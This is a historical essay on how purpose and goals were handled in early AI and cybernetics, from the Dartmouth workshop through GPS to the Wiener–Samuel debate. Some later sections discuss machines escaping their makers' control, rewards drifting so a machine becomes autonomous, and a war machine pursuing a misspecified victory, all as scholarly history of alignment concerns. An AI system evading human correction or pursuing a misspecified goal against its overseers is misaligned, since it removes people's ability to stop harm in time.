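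Shannon's section could have appeared in a cybernetics journal. He proposed to study networks in which information flows around closed loops, and he remarked that delay then becomes very important, as it does for a torpedo that acts on a late signal. He also proposed to model the brain together with the environments it had to cope with. He noted that people who discuss mechanized intelligence often think of proving theorems, writing music or playing chess, but he wanted to start with very simple cases and work up to such activities. At least one of the four organizers therefore did not fit the picture of symbolic AI as a field that began with the most abstract human thought.

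Rochester had been simulating nerve nets on IBM's machines to test a theory of the psychologist Donald Hebb. He reported that too many links between neural activity and problem solving were still unknown, so he planned to try writing a problem-solving program directly. He thought both copying the brain and writing such a program would probably succeed eventually, but did not claim to know which would be quicker.

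The organizers departed most sharply from cybernetics in their emphasis on programs. They wrote that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", rather than the capacity of existing machines. McCarthy said in his review that this idea received its first public emphasis at Dartmouth, and that Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch and Ashby had not thought in those terms. Ashby, for example, had built the Homeostat from magnets and switches, whereas a programmer could have written its rules for a general-purpose computer and changed them quickly.

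But this difference was only about a year old. McCarthy admitted that he and Minsky had not assumed programmable computers in their earlier work, and that he hardly thought about using them until 1955. The British mathematician Alan Turing had made the case for programs in 1950, in a paper that few of them had read. Programming also did not rule out anything cyberneticists cared about, because a computer can simulate a feedback loop. A programmer has to write down the loop's target, and can ask whether it is the right one as easily as someone who sets a target with a dial.

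### Goals in the proposal

Minsky wrote about goals more directly than the other organizers. He described a machine with input and output channels and an internal means of varying its responses. If someone places it in a suitable environment and gives it a criterion of success or failure, it can learn by trial and error to show "goal-seeking" behavior. The quotation marks are Minsky's. His machine would acquire this behavior through training, whereas a torpedo corrects an error that its designer specified.

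He thought such a machine would progress only by "painfully slow steps" unless it could form abstractions. Suppose, for example, that the machine meets ten situations in a row and has four possible responses to each. If a trainer marks every response immediately, the machine needs at most four tries per situation, or forty in all. If it learns only at the end whether the whole run succeeded, and one wrong response makes the run fail, it may have to try 4¹⁰ sequences, about a million. But if it can recognize that the ten situations are of just two kinds, and that each kind calls for one response, only 16 combinations are left.

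Minsky wanted the machine to form abstractions of its movements as well as its sensations, and to pair the two so that it could work out what each kind of movement would change. It would gradually build a model of its environment and try out solutions in that model before acting. He expected this to make its behavior look rather imaginative.

Rochester took a similar idea from the British psychologist Kenneth Craik, who thought that the brain builds little engines that simulate the world. In Rochester's account, a person's circumstances and "certain internal habits or drives" set a goal, which he defined as a desired condition in the future. The engine predicts what an action would lead to, and the person acts if the prediction matches the goal. Unlike a thermostat, which compares its target with a measurement, the person compares the goal with a forecast. Because the goal is inside the person,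 the account can also easily explain why someone hunts for a pin that isn't there, which the 1943 paper could not easily explain.

The organizers still wrote in terms of goals. They did not argue about whether machines can have them, which fits Newell's later view that cybernetics had settled that question. But they barely addressed how to specify those goals. Minsky's machine is "given" its criterion of success, and he did not discuss what would happen if the criterion were poor. Rochester came closest when he remarked that a programmer is annoyed only at himself when a machine gets confused by slightly contradictory rules. He hoped that randomness would help a machine overcome "the shortsightedness and prejudices of the programmer". He knew that a machine follows what someone wrote and not what that person meant, but he treated this as a nuisance of programming.

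The organizers wrote nothing about social consequences. They did not mention employment, war, or how people would keep control of a machine that improves itself. They gave self-improvement three sentences in their list of topics, and in the last they suggested that it "can be studied abstractly as well".

The organizers almost certainly knew that machines might have worrying effects. Shannon's *Computers and Automata* (1953), a review of machines that play games and learn, began with Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, the satirical novel in which machines evolve as animals do and people destroy them for fear of becoming their servants. The grant proposal's omission of such effects is weak evidence that the concern had been lost, since the proposal was a request for a summer's salaries and train fares. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had not discussed social effects in their 1943 paper either, and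 Wiener kept most of his warnings for magazines and books.

Much later, in notes from 1987, McCarthy listed science fiction among the sources of the idea of thinking machines, but observed that robot stories require ideas about the effects of such machines and none about how to build them. He evidently thought of these as separate subjects, and the workshop was about how to build them.

### Who came to Dartmouth

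Judging by the guest list, the organizers were not trying to keep cybernetics out. At the meeting with Morison in June 1955, McCarthy and Shannon suggested Ashby, Hebb and possibly Donald MacKay, a founder of the British school of information theory. Oliver Selfridge, who had a connection with Wiener's group, was also proposed, and Minsky strongly supported including him. In May 1956 McCarthy sent Morison the names of 11 people he expected. Six were to stay for the whole summer, including Julian Bigelow, Wiener's partner on the anti-aircraft predictor and a coauthor of the 1943 paper.

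Far fewer people stayed than McCarthy had planned, as the notes that Grace Solomonoff collected from Ray Solomonoff and More make clear.

| Person | Expected | Recorded at Dartmouth |
|---|---|---|
| Julian Bigelow | whole summer | gave a talk on August 15, and was probably there on August 7 |
| Donald MacKay | whole summer | did not come |
| Oliver Selfridge | four weeks | led a discussion, date unknown, and was probably there on August 7 |
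| Ross Ashby | suggested in 1955, but not among the 11 | July 23 (gave a talk) and July 24 |
| Warren McCulloch | not among the 11 | July 10 and 24, and possibly 25 |
| Newell and Simon | first two weeks | a few days |

The workshop ran from June 18 to August 17. Ray Solomonoff listed 20 attendees, including himself, but between three and eight attended on a typical day. Only he, McCarthy and Minsky are supposed to have stayed throughout, and even Minsky is missing from Trenchard More's attendance record for the fifth week. McCarthy mostly blamed the participants, who had their own research plans and "weren't much deflected from them". He also mentioned that the foundation's grant was about half the amount requested and arrived in December, after most people had made plans for the summer.

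Ashby's talk on July 23 is the best-documented meeting of the two camps. He mentioned his new book, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, and explained how the Homeostat works. Ray Solomonoff noted as a weakness that the machine has no memory of earlier solutions. If it learns to handle one situation and then another, relearning the first takes as long as it did originally. Trenchard More noted that the time the machine needs grows exponentially with the number of its units.

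McCarthy cared about the second weakness. According to Solomonoff's notes, he held that the only real problem was search and how to speed it up, and Ashby "feels the same but has fewer ideas". Ashby was fascinated that a table of random numbers contains everything one could want, so that the whole problem is to select from it. This is very close to McCarthy's formulation, in which the machine can test any candidate *p* and the difficulty lies in finding the right one. They disagreed about pace and method. Ashby wanted to begin slowly, as evolution had, and work up to more complex behavior. In the part of the Homeostat that interested them both, switches step from one setting to the next until the machine passes a test, so analog feedback was not the issue. McCarthy's later complaint about "analog feedback" was therefore a fair criticism of much of cybernetics, but not of the work Ashby came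 to Dartmouth to explain.

### Wiener's absence

Wiener did not come, and there is no sign that anyone invited him. His name appears on a list More made that summer of 32 people in rough order of their "attendance, interest, centrality or suggested attendance", with Pitts at number 29 and Wiener at number 30. Somebody may have suggested that Wiener attend, or More may have thought he was interested in the subject.

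After the workshop McCarthy listed 47 people who had taken part or whom he knew to be interested in artificial intelligence, so that he could send them documents. The list includes Ashby, Bigelow, McCulloch, MacKay and Selfridge. It also includes several people at MIT, one of them the mathematician Hartley Rogers, who was in Wiener's own department. It does not include Wiener or Pitts. Wiener's absence is only weak evidence that McCarthy kept him out on purpose, because the list also omits Arthur Samuel, who spoke at the workshop about his checkers program, and McCarthy promised a revised version soon.

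There may also have been a practical obstacle to inviting Wiener. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, Wiener, McCulloch, Pitts, Bigelow and von Neumann belonged in 1946 to the core group of the Macy conferences, the New York meetings where cybernetics took shape. McCulloch chaired them. A few years later Wiener broke off relations with McCulloch and Pitts and never reconciled with them. By 1956 anyone who wanted McCulloch at a small workshop had a good reason not to invite Wiener, regardless of their views on feedback.

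McCarthy is the only source for what the organizers thought of Wiener. Minsky told McCarthy that he had known both Wiener and von Neumann personally but that neither had influenced him, because he did not agree with their ideas. Minsky also named McCulloch and Pitts among his influences. If this is right, he was rejecting one cyberneticist and not the field. McCarthy's remark about having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him is also only about Wiener. The personal motive was probably real, but it hardly explains a whole field's attitude to machine goals, since Newell and Simon had begun their work about two years before the workshop and did not even use McCarthy's name for it.

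### How far the break had gone by the end of the summer

The break with cybernetics was far from complete in method. On August 7 McCarthy asked the group whether they would work together on chess. Minsky was "very much against" it and preferred geometry. Shannon was interested but doubted its relevance, and Bigelow was tolerant of chess and any other approach. The group never found a joint project. McCarthy hoped to present several of the summer's results at an engineering symposium in September but missed a deadline, and only two papers from the group reached the proceedings. Newell and Simon's paper described the Logic Theorist, and the paper by Rochester and his colleagues described a computer model of Hebb's theory of how groups of nerve cells form.

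The most important change that summer was Minsky's turn from neural networks to symbols. He had come to Dartmouth with a plan for a learning machine, and he later credited the change to Ray Solomonoff, who had shown him a scheme for a machine that learns from worked examples by recombining symbols. Minsky had devised many ways to make neural networks learn, but none seemed likely to lead to what he called "high-level kinds of idea". His objection to the older methods, like McCarthy's technical one, was that they were too weak. He did not give up on goals as a subject, and Solomonoff's scheme itself included an objective, since the machine was to assign each of its methods a utility based on how well it had predicted.

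## Goals inside the first problem-solving programs, 1956–1967

### From radar crews to the Logic Theorist

Newell, like Wiener, came to machines through air defense. In the early 1950s he worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, on experiments in which crews of 20 to 30 people watched simulated radar screens and decided which aircraft were hostile. Wiener had tried to predict an aircraft's path, while Newell wanted to understand the people tracking it. Newell produced the radar pictures, which required using calculating machines for something other than arithmetic. In November 1954 Selfridge visited RAND and described a small pattern-recognition program. In *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg 1991), Newell said he came away understanding "exactly how computers could do arbitrary information processing", and he compared the experience to a religious conversion.

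Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw, a programmer at RAND, then wrote the Logic Theorist. According to Cordeschi's *AI Turns Fifty* (2007), they finished simulating it by hand in December 1955, and a computer printed its first proof in August 1956, the last month of the Dartmouth workshop.

The program proves theorems in propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies", starting from five axioms. It works backward. To prove B, it looks for an axiom or an earlier theorem of the form "A implies B". If it finds one, it only needs to prove A, which becomes a subproblem. It tries A briefly and, if that fails, puts A at the end of a list to try again later. The program takes up each subproblem only to prove the original theorem. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, remarked that working backward yields "something of a teleological process".

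Nobody needed the proofs that the Logic Theorist produced. The logician Hao Wang pointed out that other mechanical methods could prove the same theorems with far less computing. Minsky replied that Newell and his colleagues were less interested in these theorems than in how to solve difficult problems in general. They gave the program theorems to prove only as exercises, so they had no reason to ask whether proving a theorem was the right goal.

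### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist's methods were tied to logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959), in *Report on a general problem-solving program*, described a successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which kept its problem-solving method separate from facts about any particular kind of problem. They also intended such programs to explain human thinking, having argued in Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) that a program can serve as a theory of how someone solves problems because it predicts which problems that person will solve and how hard each will be.

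To apply GPS to a new kind of problem, a programmer supplies four things. *Objects* are the situations that can arise, such as logical expressions. *Operators* change one object into another, as the rules of logic do. *Differences* are the kinds of mismatch the program can detect between two objects. The *table of differences* lists the operators that tend to remove each kind of mismatch.

GPS then works with three types of goal, each of which can set up others:

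- **Transform** object A into object B. The program compares the two. If they match, it has finished. If not, it sets up a goal to reduce one of the differences, and then a goal to transform the result into B.
- **Reduce** a difference between A and B. The program looks up the difference in the table, picks an operator and sets up a goal to apply it.
- **Apply** an operator to A. If A has the form that the operator requires, the program carries out the operation and gets a new object. If not, it sets up a goal to reduce the difference between A and the required form.

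In means-ends analysis, a program chooses its next step by finding a difference between the current state and the goal, then finding an operation that reduces that difference.

Minsky reviews a small example. The program has the expression "S and (not-P implies Q)" and has to reach "(Q or P) and S". Its table lists two rules for a difference in position, that "A and B" equals "B and A" and that "A or B" equals "B or A". For a difference in connective, it lists the rule that "not-A implies B" equals "A or B". Written out as goals, the run goes like this:

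1. Transform "S and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and S". The first difference is that S is on the wrong side of "and".
2. Reduce the difference in position. The table gives the rule for swapping the sides of "and".
3. Apply that rule. The result is "(not-P implies Q) and S".
4. Transform the new expression into "(Q or P) and S". The left part has "implies" where the target has "or".
5. Reduce the difference in connective. The table gives the rule for replacing "implies" with "or".
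6. Apply that rule to the left part. The result is "(P or Q) and S".
7. Transform the new expression into "(Q or P) and S". P and Q are the wrong way round.
8. Reduce the difference in position. The table gives the rule for swapping the sides of "or".
9. Apply that rule to the left part. The result is "(Q or P) and S".
10. Transform this into "(Q or P) and S". There is no difference, so the program stops.

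*General Problem Solver*, a short reference article, reprints the start of a trace from Newell and Simon's 1972 book. The trace is for a nearly identical problem and begins with the same sequence of transform, reduce and apply.

Every operator in this example fits as soon as the program tries it. Subgoals pile up when one does not. Suppose that the program has to turn "P implies Q" into "not-P or Q". The difference is again in the connective, but the rule for replacing "implies" needs an expression that begins with a "not", and this one begins with P. The program therefore leaves the rule waiting while it looks for a way to supply the missing "not". If its table also contains the rule that A equals "not-not-A", it can turn P into "not-not-P". At that moment the program is holding five goals:

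- transform "P implies Q" into "not-P or Q";
- reduce the difference in connective;
- apply the rule for replacing "implies";
- reduce the difference between P and something that begins with "not";
- apply the rule for double negation.

The program finishes the last goal first and works back up the list. The expression becomes "not-not-P implies Q", so the pending rule now fits and produces "not-P or Q". The person who typed in the problem supplied only the first of the five goals, and the program formed the other four.

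Subgoals shorten the search. Minsky gives the example of a problem that takes 20 steps with ten choices at each step, which makes 10²⁰ possible sequences. Four well-placed subgoals divide it into five searches of four steps each, or 50,000 sequences altogether. But means-ends analysis is not guaranteed to find a solution. In a sliding-tile puzzle, a player often has to move a tile that is already in the right place, and a program that only removes differences will not make that move.

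### The trace beside a feedback loop

The heated room from the start of this history, where the device corrects half of the gap after each reading, makes a convenient comparison.

| Step | Heated room | General Problem Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 20 degrees | "(Q or P) and S" |
| 1 | 16 degrees; gap of 4; warm by 2 | "S and (not-P implies Q)"; wrong position; swap the sides of "and" |
| 2 | 18 degrees; gap of 2; warm by 1 | "(not-P implies Q) and S"; wrong connective; replace "implies" with "or" |
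| 3 | 19 degrees; gap of 1; warm by 0.5 | "(P or Q) and S"; wrong position; swap the sides of "or" |
| 4 | 19.5 degrees; gap of 0.5; warm by 0.25 | "(Q or P) and S"; no difference; stop |

Each line contains a present state, a difference from the target and an action that reduces the difference. Minsky wrote that a problem defines no other goal than "to reduce the 'difference' between the present state and the desired state". The resemblance to feedback extends to individual instructions. A conditional branch makes a computer compare two numbers and choose its next step according to which is larger. Cordeschi describes this as how a digital computer simulates a device controlled by feedback.

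The first contrast between the two columns is in what counts as a difference. The room's gap is a number, and the device uses its sign to determine which way to act and its size to determine how strongly. "Wrong connective" is only a category, so GPS needs a table to connect it with an action. Someone has to fill in that table well, just as someone has to choose the gain of a feedback loop.

Second, the device warms a real room, while GPS changes an expression in its own memory. If someone opens a window, the next reading shows the room getting colder, and the device responds. GPS takes no readings and works from a model of the problem, so its answer is only as good as that model. But it can undo a bad step, unlike a torpedo that has turned the wrong way. Its results also have no effect until somebody uses them, so the control question hardly came up.

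The third difference is that GPS stops once its current state matches the goal, and it does not check whether its solution later fails. The device keeps the room near 20 degrees for as long as it has power.

In both columns, somebody supplies the top-level goal as fixed data, and neither process can change it. Because GPS works from a stored description of its target, it can look for a proof that does not exist. The 1943 paper could not easily explain this kind of search.

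### Feedback as a unit of plans

Psychologists soon combined the two approaches. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) proposed replacing the reflex arc, in which a stimulus simply sets off a response, with a unit they called TOTE, for "test, operate, test, exit". For example, someone hammering a nail checks whether the head sticks out (test), hits it (operate), checks again (test), and stops when the head is flush with the wood (exit).

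The first three parts are a feedback loop. The exit, which a thermostat lacks, lets the unit serve as one step in a plan, because the carpenter can then go on to the next nail. The "operate" part can also contain smaller units, such as raising the hammer until it is high enough. Her plan is therefore layered like GPS's goals, but she tests it by looking at the nail, whereas GPS would check its memory. The book's central problem, as quoted by the psychologist Lois Bloom, is how actions are "controlled by an organism's internal representation of its universe".

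Minsky thought *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960) was the first major work in psychology to show the influence of artificial intelligence. It is also good evidence that people could adopt the vocabulary of programs and still explain behavior mainly through feedback. The book describes behavior as a hierarchy of units, each of which acts until a test is met. Each unit's test comes from the unit above it, so a carpenter checks the nail because she is putting up a shelf. The hierarchy can have many levels, but the top unit has none above it, so its test must come from somewhere else.

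### Rewards, credit and cybernetics in Minsky's survey

Minsky submitted his survey of the field in October 1960. It opens with a visitor to Earth who hears that people must restrain thinking machines before the machines overwhelm them, and also hears complaints about the machines' "slavish obedience". Minsky thought that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence the coming era and "quite possibly" dominate it. He explicitly set aside the question of controlling them, because his technical paper was meant to describe first steps rather than guess about the future.

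Minsky found it "hard to see how one can solve problems without thoughts of purposes", although scientists had long been told to avoid teleological language. He considered the difficulty with such language "technical, not philosophical". For example, a chess program would benefit from a way to identify positions that lead to a win, but it can't play each position to the end, so it needs a quick test that is right most of the time. Cordeschi quotes a later remark in which Minsky credited cybernetics with providing a technical foundation for describing machines in mental terms.

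The survey's account of learning starts with a Trainer, who rewards a machine when it does well. The Trainer does not need to know how to solve the problem, only how to recognize success. Suppose that a machine turns right with probability *p*, and the Trainer wants it to turn right every time. After each rewarded turn, the new probability is

*p*(next) = *q* × *p*(now) + (1 − *q*),

where *q* is a number between 0 and 1. If *q* is 0.8 and the machine starts at 0.5, its probability rises to 0.6, then 0.68, then about 0.74. The gap between *p* and 1 shrinks to 80 percent of its size each time. This is the same arithmetic as a heater that corrects a fifth of the temperature gap after each reading, except that the target is in the Trainer's mind and not on a dial.

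A machine that depends on the Trainer for every reward learns slowly, so Minsky adds a device that learns which signals usually come with rewards and then produces rewards itself when those signals appear. If the Trainer always says "good" when he rewards the machine, the word alone will eventually work as a reward. If whatever regularly precedes the word can also become a reward, the machine can learn to value intermediate steps, and it may "detach itself from the Trainer, and become autonomous". Minsky warns that a chain of such rewards forms a positive feedback loop that somebody has to stabilize, and that "the values of the system may drift to a non-adaptive condition".

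In these early papers, that half-sentence is the closest anyone comes to asking what a machine's top-level goals might become. Minsky treated the drift as an engineering fault. By "non-adaptive" he presumably meant that the machine would get worse at its tasks, since he didn't discuss what a machine with altered values might do to anyone. He also suggested rewarding a machine whenever one of its surprising predictions came true, which would give it a sort of curiosity. Its builder would choose the rule for rewards, and the machine's experience would determine what it investigated.

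Rewards raise another problem, which Minsky called credit assignment. If a machine wins a game after a million internal decisions, the win does not show which of them were good. Giving each decision a millionth of the credit works only when the decisions are nearly independent. Minsky's example is a program by R. M. Friedberg for writing other programs. It generated random sequences of 64 instructions, and when a sequence worked, each of its instructions became more likely to reappear in the same place. On some extremely simple tasks, the program took about a thousand times longer than pure chance. Minsky blamed its credit assignment, because a single instruction is useful only in combination with others.

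He agreed with Newell on the remedy, which was to divide the task into goals and to reward whatever produced a subgoal when the goal above it was achieved. Goals thus had a second use in these programs, as the unit by which a machine could measure its success. (Later researchers built the field of reinforcement learning around rewards and the credit problem.)

Minsky discussed cybernetics as a source of methods, and he found most of them too weak. Adaptive control devices improve their performance by hill-climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that help. Minsky cited Wiener on this technique and called it fundamental, but observed that in difficult problems a small change usually makes either no difference or a huge one, so the device rarely has gradual improvements to follow. He praised Ashby's discussion of search but dismissed Ashby's idea of ultrastability (the Homeostat's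 way of changing its own wiring until it settles) as "little more than the property of a machine to search until something stops it". He expected that machines built from simple, randomly connected elements would never compete with deliberately designed ones in solving problems. He did not mention cybernetics' interest in goals.

Minsky also disagreed with a letter that Arthur Samuel had published in *Science* a month earlier. Samuel argued that machines cannot think because they do only what people instruct them to. Minsky replied that programmers still may not know what will happen, since a programmer might set up an evolving system whose limits are "unclear and possibly incomprehensible" to him. This comes very close to the control question, but Minsky concluded that the programmer should not get all the credit for the machine's intelligence, and he said nothing about how anyone would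 correct such a system.

### Neisser's objection

The psychologist Ulric Neisser knew this work well and had written about pattern recognition with Selfridge. In a 1963 article in *Science*, "The Imitation of Man by Machine", he named three features of human thought that no existing or planned program had. Human thinking is part of a process of growth that builds on itself, it begins in close association with emotions, and it nearly always serves "not one but a multiplicity of motives at the same time".

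The third point is about top-level goals. A father who plays chess with his daughter may want to win, to teach her something and to keep her from giving up, and a single move can serve all three goals. GPS also has many goals at any moment, but they are all steps toward solving the problem someone typed in. It cannot lose interest in that problem or decide that something else matters more.

Simon (1967) replied four years later in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*. He called Neisser's views "perceptive and informed" and agreed that most existing programs seemed to be "driven by a single top-level goal". But he thought the difference between these programs and human thinking could be overcome, and he set out to show how a system that does one thing at a time could still have many motives. He left growth and development for another paper.

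He begins by explaining that a program can drop a goal because it has achieved it, because the result is good enough, because time has run out, or because everything it tried has failed. This matters for a system with several needs, because a goal that never ended would shut out all the others.

The simplest way to handle several goals is then a queue. If an animal becomes thirsty while it is looking for food, it finds the food before it looks for water. For this to work, Simon says, meeting all the needs must take only a small part of the available time, and the animal must feel each need early enough. Suppose that an animal needs two hours to find water every 12 hours, and four hours to find food every 48. That takes a quarter of its time, so the first condition probably holds. But if it becomes thirsty just as it starts looking for food, it will spend four hours finding food and two more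 finding water, so it must become thirsty at least six hours before it would collapse.

A queue serves motives one after another, which is not quite what Neisser meant by "at the same time". Simon's other proposal comes closer. He suggests that a goal can be a whole set of conditions, none of which has to be "the" goal. His example is a gentleman who dresses for dinner and eats legally obtained roast beef with a knife and fork. Simon says we could describe the man's goal as dining in his dinner jacket just as well as satisfying his hunger. He adds that existing chess programs already weigh several considerations, such as protecting pieces and controlling the center. This example is weaker because those considerations all serve winning, whereas the father's wish to encourage his daughter might require him to lose.

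The last mechanism is the interrupt, which handles urgent needs. Part of the system must monitor for them almost continuously and be able to suspend whatever the system is doing. Simon lists three kinds of trigger: signs of danger such as a loud noise, bodily needs that have passed a threshold, and alarming associations in memory. He identifies this mechanism with much of what people call emotion. For example, an inexperienced cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to look at the road. With practice, keeping her balance becomes one of the conditions of the activity, and the interruptions and much of the fright stop. EPAM, a program that simulated rote learning, already had a simple interrupt that stopped its learning when a new syllable appeared.

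Simon had a good answer to the claim that programs could not handle more than one motive, but he was less convincing about how motives fit together. Something has to determine which of two conflicting conditions gives way and where the thresholds for interrupts are set. Evolution and experience have set these priorities in animals, but somebody would have to choose them for a machine. Simon did not pursue this, because his subject was "the behavior of humans, not the capabilities of computers". For the same reason, his interrupts do not answer the control question. They let a person react to a falling rock, but he did not consider whether they would let someone else stop a machine.

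### What the programs took as given

GPS creates, stores, orders and discards goals, and a programmer can print out the list, whereas a feedback loop contains a single target that its designer may never need to call a goal. The first decade of programs is therefore strong evidence against any account of the split in which symbol manipulation removed purpose from researchers' attention.

Minsky confined most of his survey to "well-defined" problems, in which "we are given some systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable". For the program, the top-level goal of such a problem cannot be wrong, because whatever passes the test is a solution. The restriction was sensible for studying how search works, but it excluded the question of how to specify the right goal from the researchers' technical work. Newell and his colleagues even proposed that GPS search for better differences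 to put in its own table. This would have improved how GPS pursued its goals, but they would still have had to supply the standard for a good table.

It is hard to attribute the programs' externally supplied goals to their use of symbols, because Ashby set the limits of his Homeostat, which did not use symbols, just as firmly as programmers set the theorems to be proved. A simpler explanation is that the programs were meant to simulate human thinking. A student doing a logic exercise in a laboratory gets the goal from someone else, so a program that simulates the student should too.

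But the choice of method somewhat influenced which worries came up. Minsky raised the possibility of drifting values while discussing machines that learn from rewards. The goal expression typed into GPS cannot drift, so researchers who moved from trainable machines to programs of this kind, as Minsky had in 1956, had less reason to think about how a machine's ends might change.

Simon came closest to the specification question, although he was writing about people. He thought programs looked single-minded largely because programmers had "excessively simplified or abstracted" the conditions a solution had to meet. In the example of the gentleman at dinner, a program whose only goal was to relieve hunger would have no reason to pay for the meal.

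## Wiener and Samuel on whether machines can pursue the wrong purpose, 1959–1964

Wiener's best evidence that a machine could outgrow its maker's control was a checkers program. Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the program and had spoken about it at Dartmouth, disagreed that it showed this.

### A checkers program that learned to beat its author

According to Burck's (1964) Fortune report, *Will the computer outwit man?*, a game of checkers offers about 10⁴⁰ choices. A machine that examined a billion per second would need about 3 × 10²³ years to finish. Samuel therefore had his program look only a limited number of moves ahead, through the opponent's possible replies and its own answers, and then evaluate the resulting positions. If a move captures one piece but lets the opponent capture two, the program can detect the loss before it moves.

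To judge a position, such a program gives it a score. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, a short book published in 1964, explained the idea with three features: command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. The program can multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Wiener gave 10, 3 and 2 as one possible set of weights and 9, 4 and 4 as another. These are his illustration and not Samuel's settings. Suppose the program can reach either of two positions, with these advantages over its opponent:

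| Position | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Score with 10, 3, 2 | Score with 9, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 23 | 22 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 22 | 29 |

With the first set of weights the program prefers position A by one point. With the second it prefers B by seven.

The program learns by changing the weights. After one or more games, it reviews the record. If positions like A turned up mostly in games it lost, and positions like B in games it won, then 9, 4 and 4 fit the record better than 10, 3 and 2, and it uses those weights in later games. Burck describes another routine that stored past positions with their outcomes. After a day or so of practice, the program could beat Samuel fairly consistently. Wiener reported that Samuel, who was no expert, then studied the game a little more and began to win again. According to Burck, however, the program was consistently beating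 him in 1964.

The program changes its weights but not the standard by which it judges them. In Wiener's account, it keeps the weights that go with won games. If someone had swapped "won" and "lost" in its records, the same procedure would have taught it to lose. Learning needs a fixed standard of this kind. Suppose a program judged its weights only by whether its score for a position agreed with the scores it gave a few moves later. It could get perfect agreement by setting every weight to zero, but it would then have no basis for preferring one move to another. Its designer could prevent this by fixing the weight of one feature that usually goes with winning, such as having more pieces than the opponent, and letting the program adjust the other weights.

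The designer would then have specified only a substitute for the real goal. Wiener noticed that the value of the pieces is a good guide to winning while the board is full, but that near the end the main problem is to move into position. The checkers programs of 1960 were clumsy at finishing off an opponent because most of them used the same strategy from beginning to end. Wiener suggested a second round of learning for the endgame. That is a sensible repair in checkers, where winning is clearly defined, so a poor substitute eventually shows up in the results.

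### Wiener's article in Science

Wiener first presented the argument in a lecture in Chicago on December 27, 1959, and Science published it the following May. He began by completely rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People who believed this also assumed they could interfere with a machine at any time and change its policy, so they dismissed the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

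Wiener cited the learning programs as evidence against this belief. After 10 to 20 hours of play they were markedly better at checkers than the people who had programmed them, and he concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This overstates what had happened. Samuel could not predict the program's moves, but he could switch it off whenever he liked, and it could only play checkers. The example does show that someone can know exactly how a machine learns without knowing what it will learn.

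Wiener then argued that a machine can act so fast that people's criticism of it comes too late. He treated this as a feedback problem, because a person who supervises a machine is also correcting errors. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up, because he gets no information about his body's position. Similarly, a machine's owner may have a working switch but no information that he should use it. This is the most cybernetic part of the article because it treats the person and the machine as a single loop, which late information disrupts much as a late signal disrupts a torpedo's steering.

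One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. If the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than anyone will buy, he has about 1.8 million unsold bottles after six months. If he had counted his stock every week, he would have found out after 70,000. The instruction is equally bad in both cases, so the extra damage comes entirely from the delay.

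The factory is a weak example for Wiener's argument, because nothing in it happens too fast for a person to follow. An owner who doesn't check his warehouse for six months is mostly to blame himself. Nuclear war is a much better example. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) points out that a president who sent bombers had two or three hours to recall them before they reached the point of no return, but nobody could recall a missile.

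Wiener thought it quite likely that the military would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A checkers program can learn from thousands of real games, but a war machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to train it would probably have wiped out humanity, and the weapons would have changed in the meantime. It would have to learn from a war game in which somebody had defined victory. If that definition did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine could find a policy that counted as a victory in the game but destroyed the country.

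He compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which gives people exactly what they ask for. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man with three wishes asks for £200. Soon afterward an official from his son's factory brings him that sum as consolation, because the machinery has killed his son. The man wishes for his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses the last wish to send it away. (Minsky later used stories about wishes to make a similar point.)

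Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine in time, we had better be quite sure that we have given it "the purpose which we really desire". On this view, people can avoid disaster either by getting the purpose right or by keeping the ability to interfere. Wiener's article gives no method for doing either, beyond asking scientists to imagine where new powers might lead. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, revived his warning decades later.

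Wiener's argument does not require a machine that wants anything, but his passage on slavery seems to. He wrote that a master wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters, he argued, and Butler's catastrophe comes nearer as machines improve. But a Greek slave's intelligence threatened his master because the slave had wishes of his own, whereas the owner of the bottle factory goes bankrupt because his machine is perfectly obedient. This mismatch made the passage on slavery easy for Samuel to attack.

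### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on September 16, 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main part of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from occasional malfunctions, only what has been put into it comes out. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that it derives from these by rules the programmer has also specified. Samuel argued that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

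The idea of derived intentions describes the early programs well. A checkers program may seem determined to hold a certain square, but holding the square is a step toward a higher score, and a programmer included the score because they wanted the program to win. The four goals that the General Problem Solver forms while working on a fifth are derived intentions in the same sense.

The choice between believing in magic and believing that humans are mechanical is less convincing. Some of Samuel's colleagues would have readily accepted the second option. Newell and Simon, according to Burck, argued that people are no more or less determinate than computers, because genes program them at birth and experience programs them afterward. One can also reject both options, since a machine can follow its instructions exactly and still produce a result its programmer did not expect, without any magic.

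### Obedience and the wrong purpose

Samuel's reply mainly addresses whether a machine can have a purpose of its own, and he says no. Even if he was right, and the machine in the bottle factory has no will, the owner can still go bankrupt. The owner wants to make money, so he has a programmer instruct the machine to maximize production. From this the machine derives that it should order more sand, run at night and postpone maintenance. Each of these steps follows, by the programmer's own rules, from what the programmer put in.

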